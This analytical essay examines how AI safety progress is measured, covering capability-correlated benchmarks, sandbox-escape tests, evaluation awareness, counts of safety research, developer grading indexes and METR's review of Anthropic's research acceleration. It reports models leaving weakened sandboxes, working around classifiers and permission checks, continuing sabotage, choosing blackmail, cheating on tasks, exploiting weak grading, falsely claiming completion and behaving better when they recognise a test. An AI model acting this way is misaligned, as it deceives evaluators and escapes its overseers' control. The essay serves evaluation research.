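Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They observe that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, and they advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will probably solve anyway. On such problems, capability research does improve safety as a by-product, contrary to what the case for differential progress assumes. But the WMDP results mean that the same gains in capability also brought more knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking that could help an attacker, so the total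 risk may rise while truthfulness improves.

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since one that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation needs careful interpretation too. At −87.5%, the biology part of WMDP tracks capability almost as closely as QuALITY does, but in the opposite direction. No developer can use it to pass off a bigger model as a safer one, but comparing two different models on it mostly shows which of them knows more. It becomes informative about safety work when a developer tests the same model before and after trying to remove the dangerous knowledge.

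Comparing a model with itself would make many of the other benchmarks usable too. If a training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score and leaves its capability unchanged, the gain can be attributed to the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers would keep to a norm of making such comparisons, because developers have ignored similar norms before. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias with ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The unambiguous questions, which correlate with capability at 76.8%, serve as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric.

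When models differ in capability, a reviewer could subtract the score that capability predicts. Suppose models of a certain capability usually score 75 on a benchmark, and a new one scores 78. Only the extra 3 points might reflect safety work. This would be a fair way to check a developer's claim that its new model is safer than others of similar capability, and it needs no common unit for safety and capability. It would not show that the model is safe enough to release, since a model can score higher than its capability predicts and still be too dangerous.

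### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B were new in the spring of 2024, so the exact percentages are now out of date. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the exercise with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and four safety tests for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It measured capability by combining MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the science questions of GPQA. Ren and colleagues had examined GPQA as a safety benchmark, because its makers designed it for research on supervising AI, and found that it correlated with capability at 77.7%.

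In R-Judge, one of the four tests, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Here, too, the link with capability depended on the scoring. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The official score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

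F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. With π at 52.7% this comes to 0.69, which is more than five of the 21 real models achieved.

AgentHarm has a different weakness. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but not whether the agent refused or failed, so an incompetent model may look safe. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, and one of the lowest science scores. It withstood only about a third of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

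Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a better sample, but it would be unwise to make much of the difference between, say, 62% and 79%. The same caution applies to a finding, from 21 models, that more capable models more often chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44).

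*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that those with the same capability label tend to rank models in a similar order, whereas those with the same safety label do not. According to the study, this does not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly designed, because one safety label may cover several separate properties. But it does mean that Ren and colleagues' method cannot simply be reused to produce a safety score. They could compress capability into one score because capability benchmarks agree with one another, and safety benchmarks agree much less.

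Differential safety progress does occur, at least for particular weaknesses. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents, safety training made agents considerably less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict. Whether this progress is enough depends on what the model could do if the training failed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a model from 2019, because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon even if its safeguards were useless. Two models that refuse 99% of dangerous requests can therefore pose very different risks when they comply with the remaining 1%.

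### Fewer escapes from the sandbox

Tests of what models do when they have the chance to misbehave avoid some of these problems. In one such test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a model can reach on a computer. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

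Taken at face value, this is the kind of differential safety progress Ren and colleagues wanted to see. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws, so it should be better able to escape a weak sandbox, but it escaped much less often. Greater capability may have contributed a little to the drop, since a better model may need outside files less to finish its task. Nearly all of the drop had happened by September, when Anthropic published its results for Opus 5.5, and the remaining change from 3.3% to 3.1% is too small to mean much.

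Other measures of the same models moved in different directions. Opus 5.5 was one of the best models in the sandbox test. Without the extra safeguards of the finished product, however, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies its release. Misbehaviour also does not decline steadily from one model to the next. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, Mythos Preview 7% and Opus 4.7 never.

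In Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. It made fewer false claims to have finished a task, but it was less honest under pressure than other recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports these results. Despite the improvement over Mythos 5, it also raises the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The higher estimate may well reflect a better understanding of risk, but the benchmark scores don't show this.

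Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its responses accordingly. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

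Some arithmetic shows why this matters for the sandbox results. Let a be the share of scenarios that a model treats as a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and r₀ its rate in the rest. The test measures

r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

but anyone deciding whether to deploy the model wants to know r₀. Suppose r₁ is 1% and r₀ is 40%. A model that treats 5% of the scenarios as tests will misbehave in about 38% of them. If a later model has the same two rates but treats 95% of the scenarios as tests, the result is about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they produce almost exactly the fall that Anthropic reported, from a model that would behave no better in real use.

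Anthropic's published figures make this extreme version look unlikely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an analysis in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of the automated audits. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If awareness in the sandbox tests had grown from 32% to 43% and had always prevented misbehaviour, a misbehaviour rate of 39% would have fallen only to about 33%. Most of the drop would need another explanation, such as better training.

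But the audits and the sandbox tests differ, and a model may be most suspicious in the scenarios with the most obvious temptation. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

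An experiment outside the company did find an effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used an environment that tempts a model to cheat on its task, and added an opening sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

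Even without the added sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which suggests some real improvement. On a wider set of these environments, it cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming benchmark with an exploitable flaw, it exploited the flaw. To peralice, the model seems to lie and take advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and to have improved greatly only in set-ups that are recognisable as traps. peralice spent a couple of days on the study and calls it very tentative.

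Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the sentence in that experiment revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

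Subtracting a fixed amount from a safety score therefore cannot correct it for awareness. Developers have to measure the effect for each model and each test, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between its evaluations and real use. When Anthropic monitored real use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined. That figure is not comparable to the 39% or the 3.1%, because most everyday requests give a model no reason to leave its sandbox. A comparable rate would count only the cases where the model had a reason to.

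## Counting safety research and grading developers

Two other kinds of figures come closer than model benchmarks to measuring what developers understand. Analysts count the papers, staff, dollars and chips devoted to safety, which measures effort. Outside groups grade developers on their safety practices, but the grades mostly measure what companies publish.

### Safety's share of research papers

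*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model sorted each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety in a narrow sense; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety papers | Other accepted papers | Safety's share of the total |
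|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2026, the number of safety papers grew about 110-fold and the number of all other papers grew about fourfold. Safety research is therefore catching up quickly if measured by the ratio of safety papers to other papers, but falling behind if measured by the difference, which grew from about 2,700 papers to almost 10,000.

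The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. It counts research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, in real conditions, with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability, bias and user training. It usually excludes privacy methods, research agendas and most work on public policy. Analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO then built a classifier from keywords and similar rules, keeping a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it flagged were about safety.

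With this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 English-language safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's newer data run to 2024 but are broken down by country. The *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all. Safety's share would then be nearly 3%, but that estimate is too rough to show a rise, especially since ETO also changed its underlying database.

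The broader definition gives the smaller share. Broadening a definition can only add safety papers, so the difference must come from the total each count is divided by. ETO divides by everything published on AI in English, including a great deal of applied work in hospitals and factories, while the three conferences are selective and concentrate on new methods. Both shares are based on real counts, but people can cite 2% to make safety look neglected or 8.3% to make it look healthy.

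Narrowing the definition of safety research matters at least as much. The largest topics among the 2,328 conference papers on safety are interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model (657 papers), and alignment training (457). Training a model to follow its users' wishes also makes it a better product, and excluding alignment training lowers safety's share over the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%. The topics closest to foreseeing and assessing danger are tests of dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming, control, biological risk, governance, forecasting, and models that researchers make misaligned on purpose. Counting only these leaves 193 papers, or 0.35% of all conference papers.

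Either count could therefore rise without anyone understanding AI risk better. A thousand more articles on discrimination in credit scoring would raise ETO's share, but even excellent ones wouldn't show whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen. Understanding can also improve without raising the count. METR's months-long investigation at Anthropic led to a report, which adds nothing to a count of conference papers. Much safety work appears only in reports, preprints and blog posts, and the conference count includes just nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users.

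### Staff and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people instead. It lists every organisation its author could find that contributes significantly to the safety of very advanced AI, and estimates how many full-time workers each one has. The totals are about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers in 2025. The technical workforce therefore doubled, while the whole field, including policy and advocacy, nearly tripled. A commenter thought the list had missed dozens of organisations.

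Over the same three years, conference papers on safety grew more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744, while technical staff doubled. Most of the new papers seem to come from people outside the dedicated organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 whose text was available did. Perhaps many more researchers now care about safety. Some may also have relabelled their existing work as safety research because the subject is in fashion, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts cannot reliably distinguish new interest from relabelling.

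Neither estimate shows what share of a particular company's staff works on safety, and companies rarely disclose it. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many of their technical staff worked on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number. It reported ten or more people working on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around safeguards. The others that answered the question named teams or described their work.

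Funding is even harder to count, because funders announce it in large, mixed amounts. In its survey response, OpenAI says its foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to be invested within a year, but it doesn't give the split between the two. Philanthropic funding appears to depend heavily on one source. Of the conference papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy and ten acknowledge the next funder, so a change in that one foundation's priorities could change the count.

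### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Computing power looks like a better measure of priorities, because a company's safety and capability teams compete for the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later, the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it.

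About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the pledge. They said that leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its total never came close to 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the share at 1–2%. Fortune's sources are anonymous, but there were several, and both accounts put the share well below 20%.

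It is less clear what OpenAI would have had to provide to fulfil the pledge. According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI never established whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to safety research in general, and on that reading other teams' work would count towards it.

The effect of a pledge also depends on its base, the amount of computing power from which the share is calculated. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and pledges a fifth of that to safety research, spread evenly over four years. Safety research then gets 5 units a year. If the company's computing power triples every year, those 5 units are 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.2% in the fourth. The company would have kept its pledge even though safety's share fell by a factor of 27. A rule requiring a minimum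 share would have to specify the base, the period and the kinds of work that count.

Even a perfectly audited share would measure only effort. A team can use a great deal of computing power to train a model to refuse more requests and learn little about which requests are dangerous. It might learn more by interviewing virologists about what stops amateurs from making a pathogen, which uses almost no computing power.

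### Who grades developers, and on what

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts give developers letter grades in the domains they know, and each expert decides how much each indicator matters within a domain. The overall grade is the unweighted average of the six domain grades, so publishing information counts as much as having a plan to control very powerful systems.

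SaferAI, a French nonprofit specialising in risk management, looks only at safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% to 100%, with "we will" earning more than "we may consider". The median total was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

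| Company | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | no framework |

Stanford researchers lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose about their models. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use.

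SaferAI's scores on individual criteria are more informative about risk understanding than any of the totals. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk not yet listed, which is about as close as these indexes come to measuring foresight. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Unless a company sets that limit, outsiders can't check whether the harm a new model adds stays below it.

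### Did the companies change, or the method?

Some grade changes reflect only small differences in score. On FLI's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B− 2.7, and FLI evidently rounds down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+. OpenAI therefore fell from a C+ to a C because it missed the cutoff by 0.02 points, though the index still lists its grade as a C+ in one place. One of the seven reviewers was new, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't rule out that a stricter reviewer caused the drop.

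xAI's drop is more substantial, but it has several causes. The 2026 edition added two indicators on current harms, one for safety incidents and one for military use. xAI failed that domain, with reviewers citing reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images, including of minors. It also failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began. The incidents are facts about the company, but the index had no separate indicator for them before.

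SaferAI's method changed more. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, but SaferAI had stopped giving credit for research papers and model cards (the documents that accompany a release). Stelling and colleagues explain that the old approach favoured companies that publish a lot. That reason is reasonable, but the change makes the two editions hard to compare. Anthropic's 34% also applies to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

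The transparency index's method changed with each edition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average score of 37 out of 100 for the first edition, in October 2023, when the graders searched for public information themselves. For the next edition, they kept the same 100 indicators but let developers submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) then reported a fall to 40 and concluded that progress had deteriorated. That edition was the first to change the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that the graders set stricter standards for several of them.

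New entrants explain a little of the fall. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* gives xAI and Midjourney, both new to the index, 14 points each. Without them the 2025 average would be about 45, still well below 58. IBM scored 95, so a high score was possible under the new standard. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, but these falls may not be comparable. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta among the seven companies that submitted their own reports, whereas the graders had to write Mistral's. Mistral may therefore have lost some points for information the graders could not find.

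Rankings within one edition are safer evidence, because every company faces the same indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to second-to-last. Stricter standards alone would not easily explain these drops.

### Graders with a cause

FLI also campaigns, and it says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in The American Bazaar that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". FLI organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company filled in FLI's survey.

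The grades could still be right, since the reviewers set them and FLI publishes the evidence they saw. But FLI chooses the reviewers and the indicators, and at least one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an advocacy group of her own. Any bias would probably lower the grades overall more than it would change the ranking, so it is safer to conclude that Anthropic does better than Meta than that Anthropic deserves a C+.

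SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest. It discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind. FLI takes its framework indicators, and part of its evidence on them, from SaferAI, so the two rankings' agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI belong on top is weaker evidence than it seems.

### When grades and understanding part ways

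SaferAI scores the commitments in a company's framework but has no way to check whether the company keeps them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which came a month after the release. A company can also gain points by copying a competitor's paragraph on risk governance, even if nobody at the company has learned anything.

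Developers can also improve their understanding of risk without getting credit for it. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended searches for unexpected model behaviour, but Stelling and colleagues gave no points for them because the company's framework did not mention them. None of the three indexes has an indicator for revising a risk estimate in response to evidence, as Anthropic did after its incidents in cybersecurity tests.

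The best defence of these proxies is that outsiders can observe them. SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute the specific evidence behind a score. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so the wording matters more than it used to. Because companies had put their pause commitments in writing, FLI's reviewers could document that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to stop unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold.

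The overall grades barely reflected that retreat. Anthropic kept its C+ and Meta's grade went up. An average over 37 indicators can hide a change in the commitment most relevant to whether to release a model, so the separate findings are more useful than the overall grade.

Nobody could base a decision about a particular model on the letter grade anyway. FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, five months before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and it gives each company one grade for all its models. A regulator could still use FLI's findings to decide what to ask for before a release. For example, FLI's reviewers noted that none of the nine companies had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm.

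## An outside review of how fast Anthropic's models are improving

The graders of the AI Safety Index work from published documents and a survey. In 2026 METR got a much closer look at Anthropic, which opened internal records so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the result on November 5, together with a review of what Anthropic had told the public on the subject in August. The two documents let readers compare a developer's public account of a risk with the data behind it.

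The risk is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces their successors. Anterola and colleagues expect it to worsen other dangers, because defences against misuse may not keep up with faster progress and newer models may be harder to understand. Faster progress also leaves institutions less time to prepare for each new capability.

### What METR could see

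METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use inside the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

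The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so models that Anthropic never released could be placed on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this changed what the data show. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The data then no longer fit the argument, which can be made from public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise went on as before.

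METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. The assessment is therefore an outside analysis of Anthropic's measurements, and any mistake in those measurements would carry over into METR's conclusions.

### From index scores to "twice as fast"

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with a different selection of benchmarks. METR found that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. One year at the newer rate brings roughly as much progress as two years at the older rate.

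That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

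The choice of baseline also matters, because a slow period before October 2025 makes ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Anterola and colleagues took scores from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The table compares that rate with three possible baselines to show how large the effect can be.

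| Baseline | Points per year | Mythos's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2024 to February 2025) | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (February to November 2025) | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| The whole period | 13.3 | 3.3 |

Anterola and colleagues used only the first baseline, but the other two can be calculated from the same scores. All three multiples are higher than METR's because they measure one large jump over four and a half months, while METR's fit covers a year of models. The choice of baseline also matters, since the multiple for the same jump is almost twice as large when compared with Anthropic's slow months in 2025 as when compared with the year before them.

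METR's conclusion also rests on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that can be checked. They said a rate 1.3 or 3 times the baseline would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work.

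### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective estimate, and much of the reasoning behind it is redacted. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

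The evidence from the published interviews is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight.

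Cotra uses a simple model of AI progress to show how researchers could become 12 times as productive while the models improve only twice as fast. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers for their experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to be roughly 10 times as productive to double overall progress today.

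She finds the match with the polls surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation because the model's answer depends heavily on the square root, and employees who feel 12 times faster may be counting work that produces nothing. An earlier calculation by Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has a similar weakness. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

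### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable, and METR has twice reviewed the part on automated research. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research and so lead to catastrophe as very low. METR (2026) agreed, largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but did not think the report supported the rating. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before AI can do the research alone, which METR went on to find in the autumn.

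In August, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in this rating than before because models had reached the ceiling of its best tests. Kinniment and colleagues, who evaluate models outside the company, also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

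METR also read the private version, which was less definite. The central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

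The rounding matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is 46%. A reader of the public sentence would have assumed it was much smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

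So anyone who judged Anthropic by its public report would have underestimated both how fast its models were improving and how well the company understood that pace.

### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold requires that the rate of progress has doubled, or is expected to, and that AI is plausibly the main cause. In an example from the policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" scale grows by a factor of 9. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

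Anthropic has changed the baseline repeatedly. Versions up to February 2026 used the rate of progress in 2018–2024. The April 2026 version used the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. According to Cotra, the July version uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

METR's figures lead to different answers under the last two. If progress is now 2 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic has then doubled its pace relative to the old rate, but relative to the rate without AI it has sped up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. The July baseline is easier to check because the past rate is on record, while the rate without AI is a guess.

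In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing of November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

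If the July models crossed the line, as METR thinks they may have, the company recognised it almost four months late. Relying on expectation still has an advantage, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration will act only after it has happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast based on unreleased models, and a company could delay or hurry its announcement to suit its business.

Meeting the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to pause. Its policy used to commit it to pausing if its models outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did, which came close to a company-level version of Muehlhauser and Salamon's proposal. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anterola and colleagues quote the company's description of safety as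 "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. This is Tomasik's worry about careful developers who slow down alone, and it is a serious argument. Without a commitment to pause, though, the threshold now works mainly as a warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, the day before the amended filing.

On September 12, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, compare that appeal with METR's finding. The two are consistent if Amodei believes that only a joint slowdown would help, but his company was meanwhile making the problem more urgent.

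### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Other evidence from 2026 suggests a slower change. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

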